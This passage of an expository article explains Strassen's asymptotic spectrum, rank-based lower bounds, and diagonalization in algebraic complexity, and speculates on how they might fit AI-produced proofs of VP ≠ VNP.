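3. **Make everything comparable.** Continue adding comparisons in this way until no incomparable pairs remain. If the semiring is infinite, this step uses Zorn's lemma, a standard principle of set theory.
4. **Read off the numbers.** One can now compare any multiple of an element s with any natural number. Let φ(s) be the greatest lower bound of the fractions m/n for which n·s is below m. This φ respects sums, products and the order. Since B is below A, k·φ(b) + 1 is at most k·φ(a), so φ(a) exceeds φ(b) by at least 1/k.

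The proof shows that φ exists but gives no formula for it. This doesn't prevent a formal proof in Lean, because Zorn's lemma follows from the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's three standard axioms. But it makes spectral points hard to use, because we can know that a measure exists without being able to compute it.

### Matrix multiplication

Strassen himself worked with tensors. A tensor of order 3 is a polynomial in three groups of variables x, y and z in which every term contains one variable from each group. We add two tensors after giving them separate variables, and we multiply them by combining each term of one with each term of the other into a single term whose variables are pairs of the old ones. We write s ≤ t if we can turn t into s by replacing each variable of t with a linear combination of the variables in the same group of s. This is a more flexible form of the substitutions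 that Valiant used to compare polynomials.

The number n now denotes the tensor x₁y₁z₁ + … + xₙyₙzₙ, which represents n separate multiplications. So t ≤ n means that t is a sum of n products, each of three linear expressions, one in the x variables, one in the y variables and one in the z variables. The smallest such n is the rank of t.

The tensor for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices is

M = Σ a(i,j)·b(j,k)·c(k,i), summed over i, j and k from 1 to 2.

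The coefficient of c(k,i) is the entry in row i and column k of the product. M has eight terms, one for each multiplication in the schoolbook method. In 1969 Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications, so M ≤ 7. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks, so M² is the tensor for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices. Similarly, M^k is the tensor for multiplying matrices of size 2^k, and Strassen's method gives M^k ≤ 7^k.

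Flattening gives a lower bound. It arranges the coefficients of M in a 4 × 16 matrix, with a row for each variable a(i,j) and a column for each pair of a b variable and a c variable. The row for a(1,2), for example, has ones in the columns for the pairs b(2,1), c(1,1) and b(2,2), c(2,1), and zeros elsewhere. The b variable in a pair fixes j and the c variable fixes i, so no column has a one in two rows. The four rows are therefore linearly independent, and the matrix has rank 4.

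This flattening rank is a spectral point because flattening turns sums of tensors into block sums of matrices and products into Kronecker products, and linear substitution can't raise the rank. So the flattening rank of M^k is exactly 4^k, and any n with M^k ≤ n is at least 4^k. For 1024 × 1024 matrices, where k = 10, this gives a lower bound of about 1.05 million multiplications, while Strassen's method uses about 282 million.

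Duality lets us determine the gap between such bounds. The asymptotic rank of a tensor t is the limit of the Nth root of the rank of t^N, or roughly the number of multiplications per factor in a large power. No spectral point has a value at t greater than the asymptotic rank. Conversely, if n is a natural number and every spectral point gives t^k a value of at most n, then t^k ≲ n by duality, so the asymptotic rank is at most the kth root of n. We can take n to be the largest of these values, rounded up to a natural number. The rounding matters less as k grows, so the asymptotic rank equals the largest value of any spectral point at t. *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected* (2026) points out that duality thus turns the search for the best multiplication method into a maximization.

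Since the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2.25, the asymptotic rank of M is 2^2.25, or about 4.76. By duality, some spectral point takes this value at M. M can be flattened in three ways, one for each group of variables, and each flattening has rank 4, so this spectral point can't be a flattening rank.

*The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected* proves that, over the complex numbers, a continuous path inside the spectrum joins any two spectral points. The values of the spectral points at a given tensor therefore form an interval. Its lower end is the asymptotic subrank, which measures how many separate multiplications one can extract from large powers of the tensor. Strassen showed that this is 4 for M, so the values at M are exactly the real numbers from 4 to 2^2.25.

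The three examples use the same definitions with different objects:

| Objects | Meaning of a ≤ b | The number n | A spectral point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | a = UbV for some U and V | The n × n identity matrix | Rank, the only one |
| Channels | b can simulate a without adding confusions | n symbols that nobody can confuse | Lovász's number |
| Tensors | Linear substitution turns b into a | n separate multiplications | Flattening rank |

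### Approximations in the asymptotic preorder

The asymptotic preorder also removes much of the difference between exact and approximate computation. Consider the tensor

W = x₁y₁z₂ + x₁y₂z₁ + x₂y₁z₁.

It has rank 3, so W ≤ 2 is false. But two products are enough to approximate it, because

((x₁ + εx₂)(y₁ + εy₂)(z₁ + εz₂) − x₁y₁z₁)/ε

equals W plus terms with ε and ε². This resembles the approximation of x²y by two cubes. Multiplying N copies of the approximation gives one for W^N with 2^N products, in which the highest power of ε is at most 2N. Over a large enough field, 2N + 1 copies of it therefore give W^N exactly, so

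W^N ≤ (2N + 1)·2^N.

The factor 2N + 1 is subexponential, so W ≲ 2. For N = 20, the bound is 41·2^20, or about 43 million products. Using the three-term formula for each factor takes 3^20, or about 3.5 billion.

For large powers of a fixed tensor, then, exact computation is almost no harder per factor than approximation, unlike for circuits. A method related to the asymptotic spectrum might explain why the Claude theorem also covers approximating circuits, but neither Fortnow nor Aaronson makes that connection.

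### Why duality is useful for a lower bound

For any two elements a and b of such a semiring, exactly one of these statements is true:

- a ≲ b, so large powers of b, with a negligible number of extra copies, dominate the same powers of a.
- Some spectral point φ has φ(a) > φ(b).

Systems of linear equations have a similar property. The equations x + y = 1 and x + y = 2 have no common solution, because subtracting the first from the second gives 0 = 1. Any system of linear equations either has a solution or has some combination of its equations that gives 0 = 1, so a failed search for a solution always yields a short proof that none exists.

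On its own, the assumption that an asymptotic comparison a ≲ b is false provides little to work with, because it only rules out certain comparisons. By the duality theorem, the same assumption also provides a measure that respects addition, multiplication and the order. The rest of a proof can then use the comparison in one case and the measure in the other.

A proof by cases can work even if nobody knows which case is true. Ravi Kannan used this in 1982 to prove a lower bound for Boolean circuits, which consist of AND, OR and NOT gates. Kannan showed that for every k, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class that contains NP, has a problem without circuits of size n^k. If some NP problem has no polynomial-size circuits, that problem is an example. Otherwise, a theorem of Richard Karp and Richard Lipton shows that the whole hierarchy collapses to its second level. Diagonalization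 gives a problem without circuits of size n^k at a higher level, and the collapse puts that problem in the second level too.

Kannan's proof splits into two cases based on the answer to a yes-or-no question about NP. Claude's proof also uses diagonalization in one case, but its split comes from a variant of the spectrum.

### The variant in the Claude paper

Fortnow's description doesn't specify which objects the Claude paper compares, which preorder it uses, or what condition separates the two cases. One possible reading is based on Strassen's duality theorem, but neither Fortnow nor Aaronson states it explicitly.

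On this reading, the rank argument applies when a measure separates two objects. Flattening ranks are spectral points and are easy to compute, so they are natural candidates for such a measure. The diagonalization would apply when one object asymptotically dominates the other. A computation for the dominating object could then replace one that needs more resources, adding little overhead per factor. This would fit Aaronson's account, in which a "compression" or "shortening" comes before the diagonalization.

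The match is appealing but uncertain, because duality only guarantees that some spectral point separates the objects, and the example of M shows that that point need not be a rank. A proof along these lines would need either a further argument to get from an abstract measure to a matrix, or a variant of the spectrum in which the relevant measures are ranks from the start. The paper might instead use the spectrum to define a number, such as an asymptotic rank, and treat large and small values separately. That would also give two cases, but a threshold would separate them rather than a comparison of two objects.

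A proof about the permanent needs a variant of Strassen's theory for two reasons. First, Strassen's theory fixes the order of the tensors and then studies their large powers. Every term of the m × m permanent contains one variable from each row, so the permanent is a tensor of order m, with the rows as its groups of variables, and permanents of different sizes belong to different semirings. Second, the tensor preorder measures complexity by the number of products of linear expressions, while an arithmetic circuit can reuse intermediate results and may compute a tensor with far fewer gates than the tensor's rank.

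Changing the preorder changes the spectrum. If the new preorder permits fewer comparisons, a function has fewer conditions to satisfy, so every old spectral point remains a spectral point and new ones may appear. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, an October 2026 exposition of the method behind the 2.25 bound, defines an "operational" asymptotic spectrum with its own preorder and uses it to express limits on what the method can achieve. No published account links this spectrum to the Claude proof.

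Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs seem to share some of this strategy. Aaronson finds compression followed by diagonalization in both, and 张 reports that they share some ideas but differ at key steps. OpenAI's paper is much shorter, at 30 pages according to 新智元. Fortnow mentions the asymptotic spectrum only when discussing Anthropic's proof.

A variant for circuits must also be more precise about rates of growth. In the ordinary theory, a ≲ b only requires the Nth root of x_N to tend to 1, however slowly, so the comparison may become useful only at enormous powers. Getting an explicit bound like the Claude theorem's from asymptotic comparisons requires knowing how many extra copies a given finite power needs and how large a power fits in a matrix of size m.

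## How does the rank argument handle one case?

A rank argument shows that a polynomial is not a sum of a few simple ones. The flattening bound for matrix multiplication is an example. Fortnow's post in Computational Complexity doesn't name the matrix or any lemma in the Claude proof's rank argument. But most rank arguments follow the same pattern, and the ways they fail for general circuits limit the form the paper's version can take.

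The pattern has four steps:

1. Choose a linear rule that turns every polynomial f into a matrix M(f), so that M(f + g) = M(f) + M(g).
2. Show that M(b) has rank at most r for every simple building block b.
3. If f is a sum of s blocks, conclude that M(f) has rank at most s·r. This holds because the columns of a sum of matrices are combinations of the columns of its parts.
4. Show that M(f) has some large rank R for the polynomial of interest. Then s is at least R/r.

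### A first example

In this case, the variables are x₁, …, xₙ and y₁, …, yₙ, and each building block is a product g(x)·h(y), where g contains only x variables and h only y variables. The coefficient matrix of a polynomial has a row for each monomial in the x variables and a column for each monomial in the y variables, and each entry is the coefficient of the product of its row and column monomials. For (x₁ + 2x₂)(3y₁ + y₂), the rows are (3, 1) and (6, 2), and the second is twice the first. In general, every row of the matrix for g(x)·h(y) is a multiple of the list of h's coefficients, so the rank is at most 1.

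The coefficient matrix of the polynomial x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ has a 1 in row xᵢ and column yᵢ for each i, and zeros elsewhere. This matrix has rank n, so the polynomial is not a sum of fewer than n products g(x)·h(y). This is true even if the factors contain high powers that cancel in the sum.

For this kind of block, rank gives the exact answer. Any matrix of rank r is a sum of r matrices, each a column times a row, and each of these corresponds to one product g(x)·h(y).

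### Large rank with a small circuit

Now consider

(x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂) … (xₙ + yₙ).

Multiplying out the product means choosing xᵢ or yᵢ from each factor, which gives 2ⁿ terms. The x part of a term determines its y part and vice versa, so the coefficient matrix has 2ⁿ ones, no two in the same row or column, and its rank is 2ⁿ. But a circuit can compute the polynomial with only n additions and n − 1 multiplications. For n = 20, a circuit with 39 gates computes a polynomial whose coefficient matrix has rank 1,048,576.

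The pattern fails at Step 2, because a circuit may multiply expressions that contain both x and y variables. If f is a sum of r products g(x)·h(y) and f′ is a sum of r′ such products, then f·f′ can need as many as r·r′ of them. A few multiplication gates can therefore raise the rank to the maximum the matrix allows, so large rank alone doesn't imply large circuits.

Dividing the variables differently can lower the rank. If xᵢ and yᵢ are always on the same side, the polynomial above has rank 1. Raz's lower bound for formulas with degree at most 1 in each variable uses this idea, because under a random division a small formula of that kind almost certainly has a matrix of less than full rank. But this doesn't work for circuits. In 2006 Raz constructed polynomials with polynomial-size circuits that have full rank for every division of the variables into two equal halves.

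### The partial-derivative method

In 1995 Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson used derivatives instead of a division of the variables. Their building blocks are products of linear forms, which are sums of variables with constant coefficients, such as 2x − 3y. Suppose every term of f has degree d and f is a sum of s products of d linear forms. Ryser's formula has this shape, with 2ⁿ − 1 products, because the product for deleting all the columns is 0.

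For a fixed number k, the measure is the largest number of linearly independent polynomials among the kth-order partial derivatives of f. It equals the rank of a matrix with a row for each choice of k variables and a column for each monomial of degree d − k. Each row lists the coefficients of the derivative with respect to those variables. The matrix entries depend linearly on f, as Step 1 requires.

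Write C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The bound for the permanent then takes three steps:

1. **The blocks have small rank.** By the product rule, differentiating a product of d linear forms k times gives a combination of products in which k of the forms are missing. There are C(d,k) ways to choose the missing forms, so the rank is at most C(d,k).
2. **The permanent has large rank.** Differentiating by k entries in different rows and columns leaves the permanent of the matrix without those rows and columns. (If two of the entries share a row or column, the result is 0.) There are C(n,k)² such smaller matrices. No two of their permanents have a term in common, because the variables in a term determine the rows and columns it came from. So they are linearly independent, and the rank is C(n,k)².
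3. **Compare.** The permanent has degree n, so s·C(n,k) is at least C(n,k)², and s is at least C(n,k).

For the 3 × 3 permanent aei + bfg + cdh + ceg + bdi + afh and k = 1, the derivative with respect to a is ei + fh. The nine derivatives are the nine 2 × 2 permanents, and a product of three linear forms adds at most three to the rank, so at least three products are needed. Ryser's formula uses seven. The bound is strongest when k is about n/2. For n = 30, it requires at least 155,117,520 products, and Ryser's formula uses about 1.07 billion, so Ryser's formula is close to the best possible in this model.

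The same calculation works for the determinant. Its derivatives are smaller determinants, up to sign, and these too have no terms in common. So the 30 × 30 determinant also needs at least 155,117,520 products of 30 linear forms, although Berkowitz's circuits compute the n × n determinant with on the order of n⁴ gates. This measure has the same value for the permanent and the determinant, so by itself it can't show that only one of them is hard.

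The limit of d factors per product also matters. Take the sum of all products of 10 different variables out of 100, in characteristic 0. Its fifth derivatives give a rank of C(100,5) = 75,287,520. A product of ten linear forms has rank at most C(10,5) = 252, so the sum needs at least 298,760 of them. Michael Ben-Or observed that 101 products are enough if each may have 100 factors with constant terms. The polynomial is the coefficient of t¹⁰ in

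(1 + t·x₁)(1 + t·x₂) … (1 + t·x₁₀₀),

and one can recover this coefficient by combining the values of the product at 101 different numbers t. With 100 factors, Step 1 only bounds the rank of a block by C(100,5), the same number as for the target. The argument then shows that at least one product is necessary.

Some rank arguments do distinguish the permanent from the determinant. In 2004 Thierry Mignon and Nicolas Ressayre looked at the matrix of a polynomial's second derivatives at a point where the polynomial is 0. For the M × M determinant, this matrix has rank at most 2M at every such point. For the m × m permanent, they found such a point where the rank is m². So if the permanent is the determinant of an M × M matrix whose entries are linear expressions, M is at least m²/2. But the permanent's matrix of second derivatives has only m² rows, so its rank can't give a superpolynomial bound.

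### Turning circuits into sums of simple blocks

Rank arguments could still have led to VP ≠ VNP, because general methods exist for rewriting a circuit as a sum of simple blocks. Sébastien Tavenas proved in 2013 that a polynomial from a family in VP, with n variables and degree d, is a sum of at most n^(a√d) products, where a is a constant for the family. Each product has on the order of √d factors, and each factor has degree at most about √d. Proving that a family needs at least n^e such products, where e grows faster than √d, would therefore show that the family is outside VP.

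Researchers came very close to this. By 2014 they had extended the partial-derivative method to prove bounds of n to a power of order √d for a polynomial in VNP. But they also proved a bound of the same order for a product of matrices, which is in VP. So the bound didn't separate VP from VNP, and nobody could improve Tavenas's conversion enough for it to do so.

Limaye, Srinivasan and Tavenas also use rank to prove their theorem on constant-depth circuits, with the variables in groups of unequal sizes. To see why this helps, suppose every term contains one variable from each of five groups. Two groups have 8 variables each and index the rows, and three have 4 variables each and index the columns. The coefficient matrix is then 64 × 64, since 8² = 4³ = 64.

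A product of two factors that use different groups has rank at most 32. If one factor uses one row group and one column group, its matrix is 8 × 4 and has rank at most 4. The other factor's matrix is then 8 × 16 and has rank at most 8, so the product has rank at most 4 × 8 = 32. No other way of dividing the groups gives a higher rank, because no selection of some but not all of the groups gives a square matrix. A polynomial of rank 64 is therefore not a product of two such factors. With more groups and more factors, each factor loses some rank and the losses multiply.

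This method weakens quickly as depth increases. *Low-depth algebraic circuit lower bounds over any field* (Forbes, 2025) gives a bound of n to the power d^(1/exp(Θ(Δ))) for circuits of depth Δ, for d up to about log n. Here exp(Θ(Δ)) grows exponentially with Δ, and once it reaches log d, the exponent of n is at most a constant. With d = log n, this happens when Δ is of order log log log n, far below the depth of (log n)² that a proof of VP ≠ VNP has to reach.

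### Why rank bounds also cover approximating circuits

A rank can fall in a limit but never rise. The matrix with rows 1 0 and 0 ε has rank 2, and at ε = 0 it has rank 1. The opposite can't happen, and the reason works over every field:

1. Suppose an approximating computation has the output F = f + ε·f₁ + ε²·f₂ + …, where f is the target. By linearity, M(F) = M(f) + ε·M(f₁) + ε²·M(f₂) + ….
2. If M(f) has rank R, some R × R part of it has a determinant D other than 0. In M(F), the same part has determinant D plus terms that contain ε. This is not 0 either, so M(F) has rank at least R.
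3. The computation is an ordinary one over a larger field, which contains ε and 1/ε. If it writes F as a sum of s blocks, M(F) has rank at most s·r.
4. So s is at least R/r, exactly as without ε.

The individual blocks may contain 1/ε and have no limit, since the argument only uses their sum.

A rank argument can't prove that exact computation is harder than approximation, even when it is. The polynomial x²y is an example over the complex numbers. The first derivatives of a cube of a linear form are all multiples of the form's square, so a cube has rank 1. The first derivatives of x²y are 2xy and x², so x²y has rank 2 and needs at least two cubes. Sums of two cubes can approximate x²y arbitrarily closely, but an exact formula needs three. No other linear rule under which all cubes have rank at most r can prove that three are necessary, because x²y is a limit of sums of two cubes and its matrix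 therefore has rank at most 2r.

*Burnside Problems for Matrix Semigroup Quotients with Applications to Border Complexity* (2026) gives another example using branching programs, which compute polynomials by multiplying matrices with simple entries. For programs of a given width and degree, it constructs an explicit polynomial with integer coefficients that they can approximate but not compute exactly. A bound on rank that holds for all these programs would also hold for this polynomial, so it could not prove this. The paper instead encodes polynomials as matrices and defines an equivalence relation among them. Every polynomial the programs can compute has an encoding equivalent to zero, but the new polynomial does not.

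The same property helps a lower bound like the Claude theorem, because the theorem is meant to cover approximating circuits. OpenAI's bound also covers them, though 新智元 reports that OpenAI's Lean files check only the bound for exact circuits.

### The rank case in the Claude proof

The argument in this case has to use the assumption that defines the case. Without it, a rank argument would face the same difficulty as before, because small circuits can compute polynomials of very large rank and broad classes of rank methods have proved limits. The assumption could provide a way to break a small circuit into few blocks of low rank, or a measure better suited to the problem than the standard ones. Fortnow adds that the proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, which fits a rank argument because such arguments need little more than linear algebra.

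The theory of asymptotic spectra suggests how the assumption could supply a measure. Suppose φ is a spectral point with φ(a) > φ(b) > 0. Then the following holds for every N:

If a^N ≤ x·b^N, then x is at least (φ(a)/φ(b))^N.

This follows from applying φ to both sides and dividing by φ(b)^N. For example, let a be the tensor M for 2 × 2 matrix multiplication and let b be the number 3. The flattening rank of M is 4, so x is at least (4/3)^N, which is about 3 trillion when N = 100.

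So even a small difference between two fixed objects gives an exponential lower bound for their powers. The partial-derivative method instead requires finding a family of matrices and estimating their ranks directly. If the Claude paper's case assumption provides a spectral point that is a rank, or that can be used to construct one, this inequality could be the main lower bound in the case.

The rank argument would still leave a step to prove. It limits how small x can be in a^N ≤ x·b^N, while the theorem is about circuits for the permanent. To connect them, one would have to show that a small circuit for the permanent gives this inequality with x below that limit. The same step must fail for the determinant, which does have small circuits. Neither Fortnow nor Aaronson describes such a step, and Aaronson's account doesn't mention rank.

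If the rank case follows the usual pattern, it also covers circuits that only approximate the permanent, with no extra work. Diagonalization arguments don't generally extend this way, so the other case would need a separate proof that these circuits must also be large.

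## How does diagonalization handle the other case?

Diagonalization produces an object that is missing from a given list. Georg Cantor introduced it in 1891 to show that no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Given any list of these sequences, Cantor built a new one whose first entry differs from the first entry of the first sequence, whose second entry differs from the second entry of the second, and so on. The new sequence differs from the nth one on the list in its nth entry, so it can't be on the list.

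In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns applied diagonalization to computation. A program with enough time can simulate every program that runs in n² steps and give the opposite answer to each on some input. The problem it solves therefore cannot be solved in n² steps, but it can be solved in somewhat more, such as n³. Complexity theorists call such a result a hierarchy theorem.

There is a quicker version for Boolean circuits. Given any 100 circuits with three inputs, we can define a function that none of them computes. Three inputs have eight possible settings. On the first setting, the function takes the output that fewer of the circuits give, so at most 50 circuits agree with it. On the second, it takes the output that fewer of the remaining circuits give, which leaves at most 25. Continuing this way leaves at most 12, 6, 3, 1 and finally 0, so seven settings are enough to rule out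 all 100 circuits.

Arithmetic circuits are harder to diagonalize against. Over the real numbers, infinitely many circuits have a single gate, because x + α is a different polynomial for every constant α. The missing polynomial must also lie in VNP, since otherwise its hardness would not prove Valiant's conjecture.

### Treating the constants as variables

One can deal with infinitely many circuits at once by fixing the wiring and leaving the constants open. For example,

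γ(x + α)(y + β) = γαβ + γβx + γαy + γxy.

If we write the output as a + bx + cy + dxy, then ad = bc for every choice of α, β and γ. The polynomial 1 + xy has ad = 1 and bc = 0, so no choice of constants produces it. Computing ad − bc therefore rules out the whole infinite family with one test. The expression ad − bc is also the determinant of the polynomial's 2 × 2 coefficient matrix, so in this tiny example the diagonalization and the rank argument are the same.

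Such a test exists whenever the wiring has fewer constants than the target has coefficients. Consider multilinear polynomials in 10 variables, meaning those of degree at most 1 in each variable. They have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 free coefficients, one for each set of variables. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a wiring has t constants, with t less than 1,024. Each coefficient of the output is a polynomial in the t constants, of degree at most some number δ.
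2. Form all products of at most D coefficients, with repetition. Their number grows like D^1024 as D increases.
3. Written out in terms of the constants, each product is a polynomial of degree at most Dδ in t variables. The dimension of the space of such polynomials grows only like D^t.
4. For large D there are more products than dimensions, so some nontrivial combination P of the products is 0 for every choice of constants.

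P is a nonzero polynomial in the 1,024 coefficients. A given size allows only finitely many wirings, so multiplying their tests together gives one test for all of them. Over an infinite field, some choice of coefficients makes this product nonzero, so no circuit of that size computes the polynomial with those coefficients.

A circuit with s gates has 2s arrows into its gates. At least s − 1 of them come from other gates, because every gate except the last has to feed another gate. That leaves at most s + 1 arrows for constants. So circuits with 1,022 gates have at most 1,023 constants, and some multilinear polynomial in 10 variables needs at least 1,023 gates. This bound is within a factor of two of the best possible, since 2,046 gates are always enough. Any such polynomial can be written as g + x₁₀·h, where g and h contain only the other nine variables. Combining g and h takes two gates,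 and g and h can be split the same way until only constants remain.

The test also works for approximating circuits, which a plain list of circuits would miss. Their constants may contain ε, but the algebra is the same, so P is still 0 at the coefficients of the output. These are the target's coefficients plus terms that disappear when ε is set to 0, so P is 0 at the target too. A polynomial that fails the test can't be approximated by circuits of that size either.

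### Hard polynomials with coefficients 0 and 1

Valiant's criterion for membership in VNP requires coefficients that are 0 or 1, so a hard polynomial whose coefficients are typical real numbers isn't much use here. Hard polynomials with 0 or 1 coefficients exist over every field. One proof of this uses a bound that Lajos Rónyai, László Babai and Murali Ganapathy published in 2001 on how many patterns of zeros a set of polynomials can have.

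Consider N coefficients of the output of a wiring with t constants, each of degree at most δ in those constants. Which coefficients are zero depends on the values of the constants. For each pattern of zeros that occurs, choose constants u that produce it, and let g be the product of the coefficients that are nonzero in that pattern. Then g is nonzero at its own u. It is nonzero at another pattern's u only if all its factors are nonzero there too.

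This makes the products linearly independent. Suppose a linear combination of them with nonzero multipliers equals 0. Among the patterns that appear in it, take one with the fewest nonzero coefficients and evaluate the combination at its u. All the other products vanish there, so the multiplier of the remaining one must be 0, which is a contradiction. The products are polynomials of degree at most Nδ in t variables, and the space of such polynomials has dimension C(Nδ + t, t), so there are at most C(Nδ + t, t) patterns.

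If all coefficients are 0 or 1, the pattern of zeros determines the polynomial. For circuits with 20 gates and 10 variables, N is 1,024, t is at most 21, and δ is at most 2²⁰. The formula gives fewer than 2⁵⁶⁵ patterns per wiring, and there are fewer than 2²¹⁷ wirings. So 20 gates can produce fewer than 2⁷⁸² of the 2¹⁰²⁴ polynomials with coefficients 0 and 1, even with arbitrary complex constants. The halving method works here too. It sets the coefficients one by one, each time to the value that fewer of the remaining patterns have, and after 782 choices no pattern is left.

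For n variables, the same count shows that some polynomials of this kind need on the order of 2^(n/2) gates.

### Why hard polynomials need not be in VNP

The halving method finds a hard polynomial by searching through an enormous number of patterns. It gives no reason to think that a sum of the form Σ g(x, e), with a small circuit for g, could produce the same polynomial.

A typical polynomial is too hard for VNP. If the circuit for g has s gates, it has at most s + 1 constants, and these determine every coefficient of the sum, no matter how many terms the sum has. The dimension count therefore applies to VNP too. A multilinear polynomial in n variables has 2ⁿ coefficients, and if these are typical real numbers, polynomially many constants are too few to determine them all.

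The counting argument easily gives a lower bound of any fixed power of n. For example, when n = 1,024, the multilinear polynomials in the first 30 variables have 2³⁰ = n³ free coefficients, so some of them need at least n³ − 1 gates, while fewer than 2n³ gates always suffice. The families obtained this way are all in VP, because VP only requires that small circuits exist. But each power needs its own family, and VP ≠ VNP requires a single family in VNP whose circuit size is not bounded by any power of n.

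The coefficients of such a family can't be chosen freely, because a description of polynomial size has to determine them all. Yet no ordinary circuit of polynomial size may reproduce them. Counting constants alone can't rule out such a circuit, because it never gives a lower bound much above the size of the description.

### Kannan's theorem

Kannan faced a similar problem in his two-case proof of an n^k lower bound for Boolean circuits. Diagonalization easily gives a hard function, but the function is in too high a class.

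The classes are the levels of the polynomial hierarchy. An input satisfies an NP condition if there is a short string y that passes an efficient test. At the second level, there must be a short string y such that the test succeeds for every short string z. The third level adds another "there is".

1. **Diagonalize.** Take n = 20 and k = 2. A circuit with 400 gates makes at most 3·420² = 529,200 choices per gate, so there are fewer than 2⁷⁶⁰⁶ such circuits. Some table of outputs for the first 7,606 inputs, out of more than a million, therefore matches no circuit. Take the alphabetically first such table, and let the function be 0 on all later inputs.
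2. **Find the level.** The function is 1 at x if there is a table T with a 1 at x such that, for every circuit C and every earlier table T′, C does not match T and there is a circuit C′ that does match T′. The condition has the form "there is, for all, there is", so the problem is at the third level. The tables stay polynomially long as n grows because they cover only polynomially many inputs.
3. **Suppose NP has polynomial-size circuits.** A statement of the form "for all y there is a z" then becomes "there is a circuit that produces a suitable z for all y". This is Karp and Lipton's theorem. It moves the last "there is" to the front, where it merges with the first one, and the problem drops to the second level.
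4. **Suppose NP does not have them.** Then some NP problem has no circuits of size n^k for any k, and the second level contains NP.

The third step uses the assumption that circuits can solve NP problems to undermine that same assumption, because circuits that powerful would also make the diagonal function easy to describe.

But Kannan's argument doesn't lead to a contradiction in that case. It yields a problem that is hard for circuits of size n^k, but larger polynomial-size circuits may still solve it. The problem also changes with k.

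Hervé Fournier, Sylvain Perifel and Rémi de Verclos extended this kind of bound to arithmetic circuits in 2013. For every k, they found polynomials that have no circuits of size n^k over the complex numbers and whose coefficients a randomized checker can verify given a short proof. Their result assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's AI has since proved, as Aaronson mentions.

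The hypothesis helps with the arbitrary constants. If a circuit with complex constants computes a polynomial with integer coefficients, its constants solve a system of polynomial equations with integer coefficients. Any such system with a complex solution also has solutions modulo infinitely many primes. One can then replace the constants with whole numbers below a suitable prime p, and under the hypothesis p need not be too large. The circuits can then be listed.

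### Diagonal arguments about VP and VNP

Researchers had connected diagonalization to Valiant's conjecture before the Claude paper. In 2004 Valentine Kabanets and Russell Impagliazzo described a way to use small circuits for the permanent, if they exist. A nondeterministic algorithm guesses circuits C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ for the permanents of each size, and then checks them against the expansion along the first row:

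Cₙ(A) = a(1,1)·Cₙ₋₁(A₁) + … + a(1,n)·Cₙ₋₁(Aₙ),

where Aⱼ is A without its first row and jth column. If C₁ returns the single entry of a 1 × 1 matrix and the identity holds at every size, all the circuits are correct. The algorithm can then use them to solve a problem that a hierarchy theorem proves to be hard.

The checks test whether two polynomials of degree n are equal, and nobody knew a fast way to do this without randomness. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* lowers the degree by replacing the permanent with what it calls partition polynomials. These have a chosen degree d and about d·2^(n/d) variables, or about 10,000 variables when n = 100 and d = 10. Each input has its own partition polynomial, which seems to require infinitely many assumptions. The paper avoids this by constructing, over each finite field, one family in VNP that has all the partition polynomials as projections.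 If VP = VNP over that field, this family has small circuits, and so do all its projections.

*Iterated Lower Bound Formulas* (Santhanam and Tzameret, 2024) uses diagonalization in proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be. It uses IPS, a system in which an arithmetic circuit serves as the proof that a logical formula has no solution. The paper constructs explicit formulas that have no polynomial-size IPS proofs if and only if VP ≠ VNP. The formulas are loosely self-referential, since each expresses that certain formulas of another length, which encode VP ≠ VNP, have no short proofs. This equivalence didn't prove the conjecture, but now that the conjecture has been proved, it implies that the formulas have no polynomial-size IPS proofs.

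### Shortening a computation before diagonalizing

In Aaronson's account, the Claude proof shortens a computation and then diagonalizes. An older and simpler argument about ordinary programs does the same. It concerns satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some 0/1 values make a logical formula true. Fortnow gave a first version in 1997, and Richard Lipton and Anastasios Viglas strengthened it in 1999.

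Assume that a program solves satisfiability in about n^c steps with very little memory. Any nondeterministic computation with T steps then becomes an ordinary one with about T^c steps, also with little memory. From there the argument takes three steps:

1. **Shorten.** Suppose a computation takes a million steps. Write down 1,000 snapshots of its memory, taken 1,000 steps apart. The computation is correct if every one of the 1,000 stretches between snapshots is correct, and checking a single stretch takes only 1,000 steps. So T^c steps turn into about T^(c/2), with a "there is" for the snapshots and a "for all" for the stretches.
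2. **Remove the "for all".** The assumed program can decide whether all stretches are correct. This raises the number of steps to the power c, giving T^(c²/2).
3. **Diagonalize.** Any nondeterministic computation with T steps now takes only T^(c²/2). If c² is less than 2, this contradicts the hierarchy theorem for nondeterministic programs.

So no such program exists for c below √2, or about 1.41, because the shortening then removes more steps than the assumption adds. With c = 1.2, a million steps would shrink to about 21,000, which is impossible in general. With c = 1.5, they would grow to about 5.6 million, so there would be no contradiction.

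For arithmetic circuits, the obvious assumption gives a bound too large for a dimension count to contradict. Suppose the permanent of an m × m matrix had circuits with m³ gates. By Valiant's completeness proof, a sum Σ g(x, e) in which g has a formula of size just under 1,000 is a projection of the permanent of a 6,000 × 6,000 matrix, so it would have a circuit with 216 billion gates. That is far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ terms the sum may have. But a dimension count only contradicts circuits with fewer constants than there are free coefficients, and the formula for g has at most about 1,000 constants to vary.

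If an assumption implied, for example, that every circuit with 2,046 gates and 10 variables could be shortened to 1,022 gates, it would immediately contradict the dimension count above.

### The diagonalization case in the Claude proof

Neither Fortnow, in *Computational Complexity*, nor Aaronson names the polynomial that the proof constructs or states the lemma behind the compression. The requirements above still narrow down what the proof must do in this case.

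An asymptotic comparison would be a good source of savings. Suppose the case assumption is a ≲ b, as on the reading based on Strassen's duality theorem, and the complexity of a power multiplies from factor to factor. As an illustration, let a^N have complexity 2^N and b^N have complexity 1.9^N, and let the comparison need 2^√N extra copies. At N = 100, passing from a to b saves a factor of about 2⁷, but the copies add a factor of 2¹⁰. At N = 10,000, the saving is about 2⁷⁴⁰ and the overhead is 2¹⁰⁰. The saving always exceeds the overhead once N is large enough. An ordinary assumption of polynomial-size circuits lacks this property, because its overhead is a power of the whole size. This may be why the proof needs a case assumption from the asymptotic spectrum.

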